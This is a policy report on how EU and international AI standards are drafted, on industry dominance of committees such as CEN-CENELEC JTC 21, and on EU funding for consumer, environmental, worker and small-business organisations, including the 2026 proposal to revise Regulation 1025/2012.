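# Funding independent experts in AI standards and evaluation bodies

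## How AI standards are made, who takes part and what taking part costs

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body publishes requirements or methods that its participants have agreed by consensus. Standards set the dimensions of screw threads, for example, and limit how easily toys may catch fire. Since the 1980s the European Union has relied on standards to supply the detail of its product laws, and it is doing the same with the AI Act, its general law on AI, which entered into force in August 2024. Companies pay for much of the work on AI standards, and many of those companies will have to follow the result. A similar problem arises when outsiders test AI models for dangerous abilities, because the developer controls the model and usually has the most money. Governments and charitable foundations have responded by paying others to take part, including consumer organisations,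 trade unions, academics and non-profit testing groups. How much that money can achieve depends first on how standards are made and what it costs to take part.

Most countries have a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France. These bodies send delegates to and vote in ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, its counterpart for electrical and electronic technology. A joint ISO and IEC subcommittee, SC 42, writes international AI standards. By July 2026 it had published 44 and had 48 more in preparation, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. The European national bodies also make up CEN and CENELEC, two private associations that write European standards. In June 2021 CEN and CENELEC set up their own AI committee, JTC 21, and gave its secretariat to the Danish standards body. JTC 21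 adopts international standards where they suit Europe, according to CEN-CENELEC, and writes new ones to support EU law, including the AI Act.

The central public body in the United States is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary guidance. Companies, universities and non-profits work with it on AI through the NIST AI Consortium. Several governments also run evaluation institutes, which test AI models for capabilities and risks. The best known is Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023.

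Evaluators examine a particular model at a particular time and report a finding about it, such as whether it can help an unskilled person break into a computer network. A standard covers a whole class of products and stays in force until a committee revises it. Influencing a standard therefore takes patience and a place on a committee, while evaluating a model takes access to it and the skill to test it. A standard can also prescribe how to evaluate. One JTC 21 draft, prEN 18281, sets out how to select, apply and interpret measures of the quality of computer vision systems.

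### The path of a European standard

Under the approach the EU adopted in 1985, legislation states "essential requirements" and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. The AI Act, for example, requires providers of high-risk AI systems (those for uses such as hiring, education or critical infrastructure) to reduce the risk to health, safety and fundamental rights to an "acceptable" level, but it gives no threshold. The people who write the standard have to work out what a provider must do to reach that level.

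The process starts when the European Commission sends a standardisation request to the standards organisations. It issued one for AI in May 2023, before legislators had finished the Act, with a deadline of April 2025. When that deadline slipped, it issued a new request with a deadline of August 2026, according to the committee's slides in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). The Commission's public FAQ on AI standards lists ten areas that the request covers, including risk management, dataset quality, human oversight, cybersecurity and the provider's quality management system. All ten concern high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, the Commission has endorsed a voluntary code of practice, which has no comparable legal effect.

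Most of the work happens in the next stage, drafting. JTC 21 divides its projects among five working groups, whose members are experts nominated mainly by national standards bodies. An editor maintains the text, the experts send in comments, and the group debates them until it reaches consensus. The workload can be heavy. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) runs for JTC 21, reports that in late 2025 the group on risk management was finishing a review of more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions. Commission officials attend as observers, explaining the law and commenting on drafts but not writing the text. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every AI Act draft and criticised, among other things, how detailed the requirements were.

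The drafting of the European standard on quality management systems is one example of what the experts argue about. ISO and IEC had already published an international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, and some participants wanted Europe to adopt it. The Commission judged it unsuitable because it deals with risks to the organisation, whereas the AI Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and rights. The dispute took up more than a year, according to people interviewed for *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying. JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the international text line by line, keeping what fitted and departing from the rest. This produced a separate European draft, prEN 18286 ("pr" marks a draft, "EN" a European standard).

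A mature draft goes out to public enquiry. Each national standards body publishes the text and collects comments in its country, where anybody may comment without joining the body. The quality management draft was the first of the requested AI standards to reach this stage, and its enquiry closed on 22 January 2026. Some national consultations close before the European deadline, so an organisation that checks only the European deadline can miss its chance to comment. The experts then work through the comments, and JTC 21 has set strict time limits on that phase for the AI standards. The Commission has undertaken to assess each requested draft before its enquiry, to catch legal defects while the text can still change.

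After the enquiry, the national members of CEN and CENELEC normally hold a formal vote, followed by ratification. Organisations that represent consumers, workers, the environment or small firms have no vote, but they may attach an Opinion to the ballot. By July 2026 CEN and CENELEC had published the quality management standard as EN 18286:2026. The other main standards for the Act, including those on risk management, datasets, bias and cybersecurity, were still drafts.

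A standard published by CEN and CENELEC gains legal force only once the European Commission cites it in the Official Journal of the European Union, where the EU publishes its laws. The Commission first checks the text against the law, using an annex that matches clauses of the standard to articles of the AI Act. Its checklist covers, for example, whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether somebody else could reproduce the tests. In its February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission confirmed that it had not yet cited any standard for the AI Act.

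Citation triggers the *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities must presume that a product that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A regulator who believes that such a product breaks the law has to show that it does, whereas a company that doesn't follow the standard can comply in another way but has to show that it has. For most high-risk AI systems, the provider assesses its own conformity, so its own staff will usually check the system against the text that JTC 21 wrote. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a cited standard, and the Commission may then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

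The first published standard for the Act came about three years after the first request. Because of the delay, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to tie the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, and legislators later moved the start to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For anyone considering paying experts to take part, the order of events matters as much as the length, because the formal openings for the public come late, when the structure of the text has already settled. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions, so a company with an existing internal policy can set the initial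 framework.

### Who sits in JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC publish no list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore made its own list of 143 people, published in January 2025. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", added people whom others' posts clearly described as members, and found a few more through speaker biographies and similar material.

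| Group | People | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society (non-profit and campaigning organisations) | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together make up 55% of the sample. More than half of the corporate representatives came from European companies, usually one person per company. There were fewer American firms, but they sent more people each. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees in the sample. All four representatives of Chinese corporations worked for Huawei.

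The count has limits, most of which Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledges. It relies on what people write about themselves online, and the researchers could not confirm every membership. It is also incomplete. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts above 200, and *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, puts it above 300. If the larger figure is right, the sample covers less than half the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to expect a bias in who reports membership online. That seems too quick, because a consultant who hopes to sell advice on the AI Act, unlike a civil servant, has a commercial reason to advertise a seat on the committee that writes its standards.

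In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of JTC 21's experts. It cited the results of a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group on inclusiveness, chaired by ETUC, sent to committee members and experts in March 2025, asking about their nationality, gender and the interests they represent (ETUC, 2025). A year before this reply, the Commission had written to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry "still represents the majority of participants". The questionnaire results are on an internal CEN-CENELEC platform, and the Commission's reply gives neither a response rate nor a definition of "independents".

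The two counts may be closer than they look. In Corporate Europe Observatory's sample, the academics, civil society and the 29 people in the last row make up 65 of 143, or 45%. Suppose those 29 are mostly officials and others whom the questionnaire would also have placed outside industry. The non-industry share would then have passed one half if seven of the 24 consultants had described themselves as "independent". Much of the disagreement may therefore be about consultants, who are the hardest group to classify because they need not declare publicly whose interest they are paid to represent. One expert with long experience told Corporate Europe Observatory of people from seven countries raising their hands to voice similar opinions when "they all have the same line manager". That is a single anonymous account, although Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation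 BEUC, described similar episodes.

A headcount is a poor measure of influence. An officer active in one national AI committee estimated that some twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write. The few civil society participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they take a very active part in working groups and believe they make a difference there. The composition of the national committees may matter more, since national delegations hold the votes. *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, by Kroet for Euronews, gives the corporate share of the AI committee as 56% in France, 50% in the United Kingdom and 58% in the Netherlands, the three countries whose lists Corporate Europe Observatory analysed. Two of the 89 British members came from civil society. A large company with offices in several countries can join several of these committees at once, which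 a small firm or a charity can rarely do.

There is less evidence about SC 42, the international committee. People who attend both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies dominate SC 42 almost entirely. When Corporate Europe Observatory published its report, a Huawei vice-president chaired the committee, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA led some of its working groups. The attendees' impression is plausible, but nobody has published a count of participants.

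Better data on JTC 21 would require the standards bodies to disclose experts' affiliations. The Commission says it cannot supply them because the internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. It also rejected the suggestion that JTC 21 follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, because that rule would exclude providers of AI systems from a standards committee. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case in November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and noted that the Commission meaningfully reviews the standards, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness.

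### What a seat costs

Taking part requires time above all. A participant in JTC 21 has to read drafts, write comments in the prescribed form, and attend working-group meetings to defend them, for as long as the project lasts. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC called it "a full-time job" to consolidate feedback while taking an active part in meetings. In a presentation within CEN and CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), ETUC staff said that before joining a committee they ask whether the standard directly affects workers, whether they have an expert who can contribute, and whether they can afford it "over several years". ETUC has the equivalent of 3.6 full-time staff overseeing its standards work and about 14 to 17 experts in committees, who together have to cover machinery, protective equipment and wind turbines as well as AI.

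Taking part also requires several kinds of knowledge. An expert on AI testing may know nothing of European product law, and a human rights lawyer may not be able to judge a robustness metric. Both also have to learn a procedure that some of their colleagues have practised for two decades. One non-profit participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to documents. JTC 21's own slides list the large number of experts new to standards drafting among the issues to navigate. Anyone who funds an outsider should therefore expect to pay for a period of learning before the outsider makes any useful comments.

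Experts typically also pay for their own travel and hotels. The committee has held plenaries in Dublin, Bath, Turin and Copenhagen. The Copenhagen meeting, in November 2025, lasted four days and had around 200 registered participants. Much of the work happens between plenaries, and experts can do some of it online, but SC 42 and other international committees may meet anywhere in the world.

Organisations normally take part in JTC 21 through a national standards body, which usually charges a membership fee. A multinational can easily afford the fee and can pay it in several countries, but for a small charity it adds to the other costs of taking part. Four European organisations do not have to go through a national body because EU law gives them direct access: ANEC for consumers, ECOS for the environment, ETUC for workers and Small Business Standards (SBS) for small firms. Direct access does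 not include a vote, so they need allies in the national committees to influence the votes. ETUC notes in its slides that CEN and CENELEC have 34 members and that it does not have 34 experts.

Outsiders most easily overlook the work of coordination. A company's expert needs a position from one employer. A consumer or union federation has to find out what its member organisations in different countries think, turn that into technical comments and persuade those members to raise the same points at home. It must also follow SC 42, since by late 2024 more than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 closely resembled ISO or IEC texts. In ISO and IEC, the four European organisations don't have the automatic access they have in Europe, and must apply to each committee for the status of "liaison organisation". ECOS's *Greater civil society and SME inclusion in international standardisation*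 (2025), a report for a Commission advisory forum, notes that some ISO and IEC committees had rejected requests from ECOS, ETUC and SBS. Where Europe and ISO run a project in parallel, these organisations can send comments during the public enquiry but cannot attend the international meetings where decisions on those comments are made. Dornier estimated that an organisation would have to double its resources to follow the international work properly.

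### Why firms recover the cost and others do not

ETUC staff call the business model of standardisation "pay to play". Companies have to comply with standards to sell their products, so they get a return on the money they spend on a committee seat. Trade unions and consumer groups get no such return because they sell nothing that the standards govern.

A company that takes part learns early what the standard will require and can prepare its products accordingly. It can also argue for clauses that match its existing practice, which it then need not spend money to meet. Once the Commission has cited the standard, the company also gains the legal certainty of the presumption of conformity. ECOS and its co-authors similarly describe what firms pay for their experts' hours as an investment, whereas non-profit organisations never recoup their spending and can take part only with specific funding.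 Small firms fall somewhere in between because they sell products, but one small firm's gain from a better clause may be far less than the cost of a full-time expert.

The economic case for outside money is a version of the free-rider problem. A good safety requirement protects everybody who encounters the product, whether or not they helped to pay for the expert who argued for it. Suppose an expert who costs 200,000 euros could secure a clause that spares each of a hundred million people one euro's worth of harm. The clause would be worth five hundred times what the expert costs, yet no individual would pay for the expert to save one euro, and each would do best if somebody else paid. A company that expects to lose two million euros from the same clause has a strong reason to send an expert to oppose it. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) makes the general argument that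 small groups with large individual stakes organise more easily than large groups with small ones. If nobody corrects for this, even a committee open to everyone will hear too little from the public.

Public funding is one way to correct this, since taxation collects a small sum from each of the people who benefit. The European Economic and Social Committee, the EU's advisory body of employers, unions and civil society, calls for such funding in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*. Philanthropy can also fund experts if a donor cares enough. The case for funding experts depends on them representing the public's interest reasonably well and being able to change the text of the standard, and a grant guarantees neither.

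The Commission has made the main objection, though it pays for outside participation itself. In January 2025 it called the industrial majority a "functional feature" of highly technical standards, and a year later it told the Ombudsman that turning legal requirements into specifications takes technical profiles and industry expertise. Companies build the systems, will be the main users of the standard, and know which tests engineers can run, which matters because a requirement that nobody can implement protects no one. Consensus also takes longer to reach with more people in the room, particularly if many of them are learning the procedure, and the AI standards have already been long delayed. At the Copenhagen plenary, Commission representatives attributed those delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise.

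Much of this is right, and it is a good reason not to remove companies from standards committees. It is a weaker argument against paying others to join them, because a funded expert adds a seat and takes none away. The objection is also strongest on engineering questions. How much bias to tolerate in a hiring system, or what residual risk to a person's rights is acceptable, is partly a question of law and values, on which a software company has no special authority. On technical matters, the shortage of expertise is also a reason to pay competent people who would otherwise stay away, including university researchers and AI safety specialists. Inexperienced outsiders did not cause all of the delay either. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the year lost over ISO/IEC 42001 resulted from a push by large American companies. Still, the money should go to people who know the subject or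 have time to learn it, because an expert who cannot follow the technical argument will slow the committee down without persuading anyone.

### What "independent" means

Funders and campaigners often speak of independent experts without saying what they are independent of. From here on, a participant is independent if no interested company pays for their time. A company is interested if it must comply with the standard, has its own models evaluated, or sells compliance services.

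By this test a Microsoft engineer in JTC 21 is not independent, and neither is a consultant whose firm will later sell advice on the AI Act, even if he describes himself as independent on a questionnaire. A university researcher on an academic salary, a civil servant and an employee of ANEC or ETUC all pass, but a professor who attends the committee on a technology company's retainer does not. The test is awkward for SBS, because an expert paid through an EU grant passes and the owner of a small AI firm who attends at the firm's expense does not, although both may speak for small business.

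Independence in this sense depends on who pays for an expert's hours. This definition has the advantage that participants can disclose who pays them and others can check, although outsiders cannot yet do so in JTC 21, where affiliations remain confidential. Independence is not a measure of neutrality or competence. ETUC's experts are there to argue for workers, and company experts may be scrupulously fair. Those who pay independent experts may also have aims of their own, as governments and foundations do.

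## EU grants to consumer, environmental, worker and small-business organisations

The European Union has long paid organisations to represent consumers, workers, the environment and small firms in standards committees. The money came from various programmes until 2013, when *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) gave it a single legal basis. The Regulation obliges the standards bodies to include these groups and allows the Commission to fund organisations that represent them. The four organisations that receive the money are ANEC, ECOS, ETUC and SBS. In October 2026 the Commission proposed to replace the Regulation, so the terms of their funding are now open to negotiation.

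### The duty to include and the test for funding

Article 5 of the Regulation requires the European standards organisations to "encourage and facilitate" the representation and effective participation of all relevant stakeholders, including small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), consumer organisations, and environmental and social stakeholders. The duty applies from the decision to start a project, through technical discussion and comments on drafts, to later revisions. The standards organisations should meet it in particular through the bodies that the EU funds. The wording is mild, so a committee that admits a consumer group and then outvotes it has arguably complied.

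When the EU pays CEN or CENELEC to write a standard the Commission has requested, the grant is normally a lump sum. The Commission should pay it only if the standard arrives on time and if SMEs, consumer organisations and environmental and social stakeholders "are appropriately represented and can participate". The Regulation doesn't define "appropriately", which leaves the judgement to the Commission.

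Under Article 16, the Commission may pay the running costs of the stakeholder organisations, including their work on European and international standardisation. It may also pay for legal and technical expertise, for training experts, and for informing people about standards. It may pay for participation in technical committees, but here Article 16 mentions only European standards that support EU law and policy. An organisation that wants to follow SC 42, the international AI committee, therefore has to justify the expense as part of its running costs. This makes funding for running costs unusually important in AI, where many European drafts start from international texts.

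Annex III to the Regulation sets out who can qualify in four categories: SMEs, consumers, the environment and social interests. In each category, an organisation must be European, non-governmental and non-profit, and its statutes must commit it to representing that interest in European standardisation. It must also have a mandate from national non-profit organisations in at least two thirds of the Member States, currently 18 of 27. Consumer, environmental and social organisations must be independent of industry and of other conflicting interests, a condition the Annex omits for the SME organisation, whose members are businesses.

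The mandate makes it hard for a company to set up a sham consumer group in Brussels and collect the grant. It also gives each funded organisation partners in many countries who can raise a point in their national committees. But it favours federations of long-established national groups over organisations with expertise but few affiliates.

### How the grant works

The grants come from the Single Market Programme, a multi-year EU spending programme. The agency EISMEA manages them together with DG GROW, the Commission department in charge of standardisation policy. The Regulation provides for a framework partnership agreement between the Commission and each organisation. The agreement sets shared objectives and the administrative and financial conditions, and the organisation then applies for grants under annual calls.

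EISMEA published the latest call, *Support to organisations representing Small and Medium-sized Enterprises (SMEs) and societal stakeholders* (2026), on 11 March 2026, with a deadline of 20 May and a total budget of 5.8 million euros. Although the Regulation requires a call for proposals, only four "pre-identified beneficiaries" could apply, each under a topic named after it. The topic codes indicate operating grants for ANEC, ECOS and ETUC and, for SBS, an action grant, which pays for a defined set of activities. EISMEA issued a similar invitation in 2025.

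Applicants must show how they will contribute to the Commission's priorities. The call lists several documents that set these out, including the Competitiveness Compass (the Commission's economic plan of January 2025) and the annual Union work programme for European standardisation, which announces the standards the Commission intends to request. The funded organisations have some influence on that programme, because the Commission must consult them before adopting it and again before issuing each request.

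The Commission decides the size of each grant and, where necessary, the maximum share of costs it will cover. In *Public Consultation on the proposal for a revision*, its answer to a Commission questionnaire, ECOS reports spending 2,125,536 euros on standardisation in 2024, of which 1,519,473 euros (71%) came from the operating grant. ECOS had to find the remaining 606,000 euros or so elsewhere, which a new organisation without other donors would struggle to do.

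Each funded organisation sends the Commission an annual report on its members and activities. The Commission can check the accounts, and the European Court of Auditors can inspect them on site. Every five years the Commission must report to the European Parliament and the Council on how the system is working. The standards organisations also submit annual reports, including on how well national standards bodies represent SMEs, consumers and others. CEN gathered much of the data for its 2025 report through an online survey of its own members. Both kinds of organisation therefore report on themselves. Under the Regulation, the funded organisations must describe what they did, but not whether any standard changed as a result.

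When the Commission renews an operating grant, the Regulation forbids it to reduce the amount automatically, so no formula can shrink the organisations' income year by year. The Commission can still decide to cut a grant.

### What the money buys

ECOS has the equivalent of 16 full-time staff working on standards, compared with ETUC's 3.6, and also pays outside technical experts to sit on committees. SBS uses part of its money to pay experts from the small-business sector to help draft European and international standards, according to *Four reasons why societal stakeholders and SMEs make EU standards stronger*, ECOS's leaflet on behalf of all four organisations. ANEC receives money from the EU and from EFTA (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland). EISMEA's notice gives only the combined budget, which averages 1.45 million euros per organisation, close to ECOS's 2024 grant.

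ECOS's figures also allow a rough estimate of how many full-time posts the four organisations could fund together. In 2024 ECOS spent about 133,000 euros per full-time post, including the cost of outside experts. At that rate, 5.8 million euros would pay for about 44 posts. Even if the organisations added as much from other sources as ECOS does, they would have about 61. Those people have to cover every field in which CEN and CENELEC write standards, from toys to wind turbines. Construction alone has around 600 harmonised standards. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 54 corporate representatives in JTC 21 alone, though most of them presumably spend only part of their time on it.

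The funded organisations therefore have to choose between AI and subjects they have worked on for decades. A trade union federation may reasonably decide that an hour spent on the guards of a cutting machine will prevent more injuries than an hour spent on an AI quality management system. ANEC has used foundation money for an AI task force, which suggests that the EU grant alone is not enough for work in a new and technically demanding field.

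### Where the model breaks

The timing of the grants causes a problem that a larger budget would not solve. ECOS says it must apply in advance for money to pay its experts for the period the Commission has set for developing a standard. If the committee overruns, the money can run out before the negotiations end, and ECOS fears that others could use its absence to undo earlier agreements. Most of the AI Act standards were still drafts more than a year after their first deadline, so an organisation that had budgeted for that deadline would have run out of money long before the final ballots. Companies face the same delays but can keep paying their experts from revenue.

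Others cannot get the grant. Annex III has no category for fundamental rights, academia or AI safety, even though the AI Act standards deal with risks to fundamental rights. A rights organisation could try to argue that it represents "social interests", a term the Annex leaves undefined. It would need a mandate from national "social organisations" in 18 countries, and the Commission would have to invite it to apply. The law may allow this, but the annual invitations name ETUC, which in practice rules it out.

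An AI safety organisation would be in an even weaker position. A European federation of AI safety researchers with members in all 27 Member States would easily pass the mandate test but still not qualify, because it fits none of the four categories. Article 20 allows the Commission to adjust the criteria to developments in how non-profit and representative organisations work, but not to add or abolish a category. Only the European Parliament and the Council can do that, by changing the law.

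Universities have a slightly better formal position. Article 5 requires the European standards organisations to encourage universities and research centres to take part at the technical level, but only in emerging areas and only if they have joined a related project under the EU's research programme. This excludes a machine-learning laboratory that has never had an EU research grant. Article 16 provides no funding for this participation.

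The grants also go mostly to European-level organisations, whereas national delegations hold the votes. Article 6 requires national standards bodies to make access easier for SMEs, for instance by letting them take part without becoming members or by charging special rates, but the Regulation has no similar article for consumer groups, unions or environmental organisations. In June 2023, a working group of the European Commission's High-Level Forum on European Standardisation, led jointly by SBS and CEN-CENELEC, began to collect information on access at national level and to recommend improvements. ANEC wants governments to set up their own frameworks to support participation. Without these, a funded organisation in Brussels often depends on national members who volunteer their time.

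### Commission money and criticism of the Commission

The four organisations depend heavily on the Commission, which they ought to be able to criticise. The Commission oversees a harmonised standard from request to citation. It also sets the amount of the grants, and the department responsible for standards policy helps to manage them. An organisation that receives 71% of its standards budget from the Commission has good reason to avoid angering it.

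The organisations still publicly criticise the Commission and the standards system. In its position on the revision of the Regulation, ANEC criticises how the Commission checks standards. The Commission hires outside specialists, known as HAS consultants, to assess drafts, and ANEC wants it to replace them with a permanent in-house team that includes legal, technical and consumer expertise. ECOS blames some of the delays in standardisation on ambiguous requests from the Commission. It has also asked for veto rights or binding opinions for societal organisations, which would limit the discretion of the standards bodies and of the industry majority on their committees.

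Still, published criticism cannot show what an organisation decided not to publish. Most of these complaints also ask the Commission to do more of what it already does. ECOS wants it to oversee and closely monitor the whole process for harmonised standards, and regularly reports unnecessary committee delays to it. On such questions, the funded organisations and the Commission both oppose slow or industry-dominated committees, so their agreement is little evidence of whether the money restrains the organisations. A better test would be a case in which the Commission wanted a weaker standard than the organisations did. Dependence on the grants may also affect which topics the organisations choose more than the opinions they express, because applicants must tie their work to the Commission's current priorities.

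The organisations' materials carry the usual notice that the views are the authors' own and that the EU is not responsible for them. This protects the funder from blame for the content, but it doesn't protect the organisation from losing its grant. The requirement for national mandates gives more protection, because members in 18 or more countries can object if their European body stops speaking out. Both ANEC and ECOS want more secure funding. ANEC calls for stable funding from the EU and EFTA, and ECOS wants the next EU budget to name the four organisations as beneficiaries. Naming them in law would shift part of the decision from the Commission to the Parliament and the Council. It would also make it harder for other organisations to join or replace the four.

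### The 2025 evaluation

The Commission's evaluation of the Regulation, published in July 2025, concluded that the Regulation had improved the delivery of standards for EU policy, but that major challenges remained in speed, balanced participation, access to standards and the EU's international influence. The Commission repeated these conclusions in the questionnaire that ECOS answered, and said that several barriers to participation remained, "in particular the lack of financial support and incentives" for SMEs, startups, civil society and academia. It added that some organisations lacked the awareness, skills or resources to take part effectively, and that the problem was most acute in complex technical fields where specialist knowledge is scarce, a description that fits AI.

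The funded organisations drew a more favourable conclusion about their own role. Small Business Standards (SBS, 2025) pointed out that the evaluation, and particularly the accompanying study, had found tangible improvements in inclusiveness since the Regulation began. It attributed them largely to Annex III. *SBS comments on the new Single Market Strategy* repeated the argument and added that Annex III gives the four organisations extra rights in developing harmonised standards. The claim is plausible, since a group that could not pay for an expert before 2013 and can now will attend more meetings. But SBS has an obvious interest in it, and attendance is easier to demonstrate than influence. ECOS welcomed the same improvements but added that having access "is not the same as ensuring 'effective participation'".

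Before the evaluation, Small Business Standards (SBS) did not want the law changed. Its *SBS Position Paper on the Evaluation of Regulation 1025/2012 on European standardisation* (2024) called the Regulation fit for purpose and asked the Commission to apply it fully, while acknowledging that small firms were often still underrepresented. SBS had reason to be cautious, because legislators who reopen a law that creates a right to funding can also remove that right.

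The Commission then asked in its questionnaire whether standards bodies should have to guarantee particular interests a minimum share of seats in committees that the EU co-finances, and whether the Annex III organisations should get voting rights. Either change would have gone much further than the present system. ECOS preferred to look for alternatives to ordinary votes, since a few votes for societal organisations would make little difference against an industry majority.

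### The proposal of October 2026

The Commission had announced the revision in the Competitiveness Compass, with the aim of making standard-setting faster and more accessible, according to *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives* by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation. KAN's *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape* reports that the Commission finished its impact assessment at the end of May 2026 and planned to present the proposal as part of the European Product Act, a wider package on product law. The Commission published the proposal on 6 October 2026. Its main aim was to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

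Writing for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open source and open standards, Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* and explained that it would repeal the 2012 Regulation entirely. *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (EUbusiness, 2026) gives the fullest account of the changes. Requested standards would have clearer deadlines. In defined cases, the Commission could fall back on common specifications, technical rules it adopts itself. Companies could use interim documents to show conformity while the full standard was being prepared, and the public would get free access to standards developed under EU law.

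The proposal strengthens the existing participation obligations and applies them to national as well as European standards organisations, which would have to ensure effective participation by SMEs, civil society, academia and public authorities. Including academia is a change for university researchers, whom the current law mentions only in connection with EU-funded research. However, the obligation provides no funding, and a standards body could meet it by inviting academics who cannot afford to attend.

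Another change would affect JTC 21 directly. Standards organisations would have to publish a list of all the stakeholders who take part in developing each standard, according to *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), a summary by the Greek open-technology organisation ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ that follows OpenForum Europe's analysis. CEN and CENELEC now keep these names confidential, and a legal duty to publish them would be far stronger than the European Ombudsman's recent call for more openness. Funders could then see which interests were missing from a committee before deciding whom to pay. The list's usefulness would depend on whether it includes employers and clients, since a consultant's name alone reveals little.

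#### What happens to the funded organisations

The proposal keeps a list of stakeholder organisations but moves it to Annex II. In a joint statement in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), SBS, the European Builders Confederation and SMEunited, which represents crafts and small firms, say the proposal "seems to limit" what SME representatives may do. They quote wording that ties the representatives to "standardisation activities in support of Union legislation" and to "the development of requested standards and standardisation deliverables", but concede that the proposal does not fully spell out how this would work.

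If they are right, the new wording would be narrower than today's Article 16, which covers running costs connected with both European and international standardisation and has a similar restriction only in its clause on committee work. The Commission might then pay for work on a particular requested standard but not for the permanent staff who follow the field between requests. That would make the timing problem worse, because requests start and end while an organisation has to keep its experts. The three organisations therefore ask legislators to maintain funding for running costs and for SME experts in both European and international work.

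In AI, the effect would be uneven. A funded organisation could continue to work on the standards the Commission has requested for the AI Act. The Commission has not requested SC 42's standards, although JTC 21 borrows from them. An organisation that could be paid only for the European stage would join after SC 42 had settled much of the text.

SBS and its partners also note that the proposal broadly keeps the existing framework for inclusiveness. This suggests that the four categories will stay as they are, that groups working on fundamental rights or AI safety will remain ineligible for the funding, and that the Commission did not take up voting rights for the funded organisations. Legislators who want a fifth category may not get another chance for years, given that the present Regulation dates from 2012.

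#### Reactions

The funded organisations had set out their demands before the proposal. ANEC wants legislators to settle questions of fundamental rights rather than leave them to standards committees, and it opposes speed at the expense of participation. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argued for writing such limits into the Regulation. If the Regulation included them, there would be less need for a rights organisation on a technical committee, because the committee would no longer decide how much harm to a person's rights is acceptable. However, the AI Act has already left some of those decisions to JTC 21, and a general principle in a later law would not easily reverse that.

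Shorter standards projects would cost ECOS less, and it wants committees to meet their deadlines. But it warns that fast-track procedures that restrict participation would favour particular industry players at the expense of small businesses and public policy. It would accept common specifications only if all stakeholders were included in drafting them.

The proposal to let other organisations answer the Commission's requests has divided opinion more sharply. OpenForum Europe and ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ support it because groups outside the three recognised European organisations write many of the most important software standards. Before the proposal, Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries, had asked the Commission to keep the number of recognised organisations unchanged, arguing that more would dilute industry's contribution. SBS and its partners now warn of fragmentation for similar reasons.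 Each additional standards body gives the funded organisations more meetings to cover with the same staff, and probably different access rules. ECOS had therefore demanded that any body writing harmonised standards give the Annex III organisations free and effective access.

Funding is the other shared concern. Free access to standards will cost the system money, because many standards bodies earn income from selling them. SBS, SMEunited and the builders' confederation ask legislators not to recover that cost from the support for SME experts. Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December, welcomes the proposal's objectives and repeats the three organisations' call for stronger representation.

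The larger standards and business organisations concentrated on the structure of the reform. CEN-CENELEC's *European Product Act* supports revising the standardisation, product and market surveillance rules in parallel, but in two legal acts. SMEunited told an EESC hearing in March 2026 that standardisation should keep its own regulation. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' confederation, responded to the consultation in December 2025 with its *Proposal for a revision of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012*.

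#### The two negotiations ahead

The Commission briefed a Council working party on the revision on 2 June 2026, according to the Austrian parliament's record of the European Commission's *The revision of the Standardisation Regulation* (2026). The proposal is now before the European Parliament and the Council, which must agree on a text before it can become law. Until then, the 2012 Regulation continues to apply, including its four categories of organisation.

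A separate negotiation will determine how much money is available. The Single Market Programme, which pays the grants, is part of the EU budget that ends in 2027. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) contains a compromise text for its successor, the Single Market and Customs Programme for 2028 to 2034. SMEunited has asked for dedicated money in the new budget for bodies such as SBS. The standardisation law allows the Commission to fund eligible organisations but does not require it to, so an organisation could stay in the new annex and still lose most of its income.

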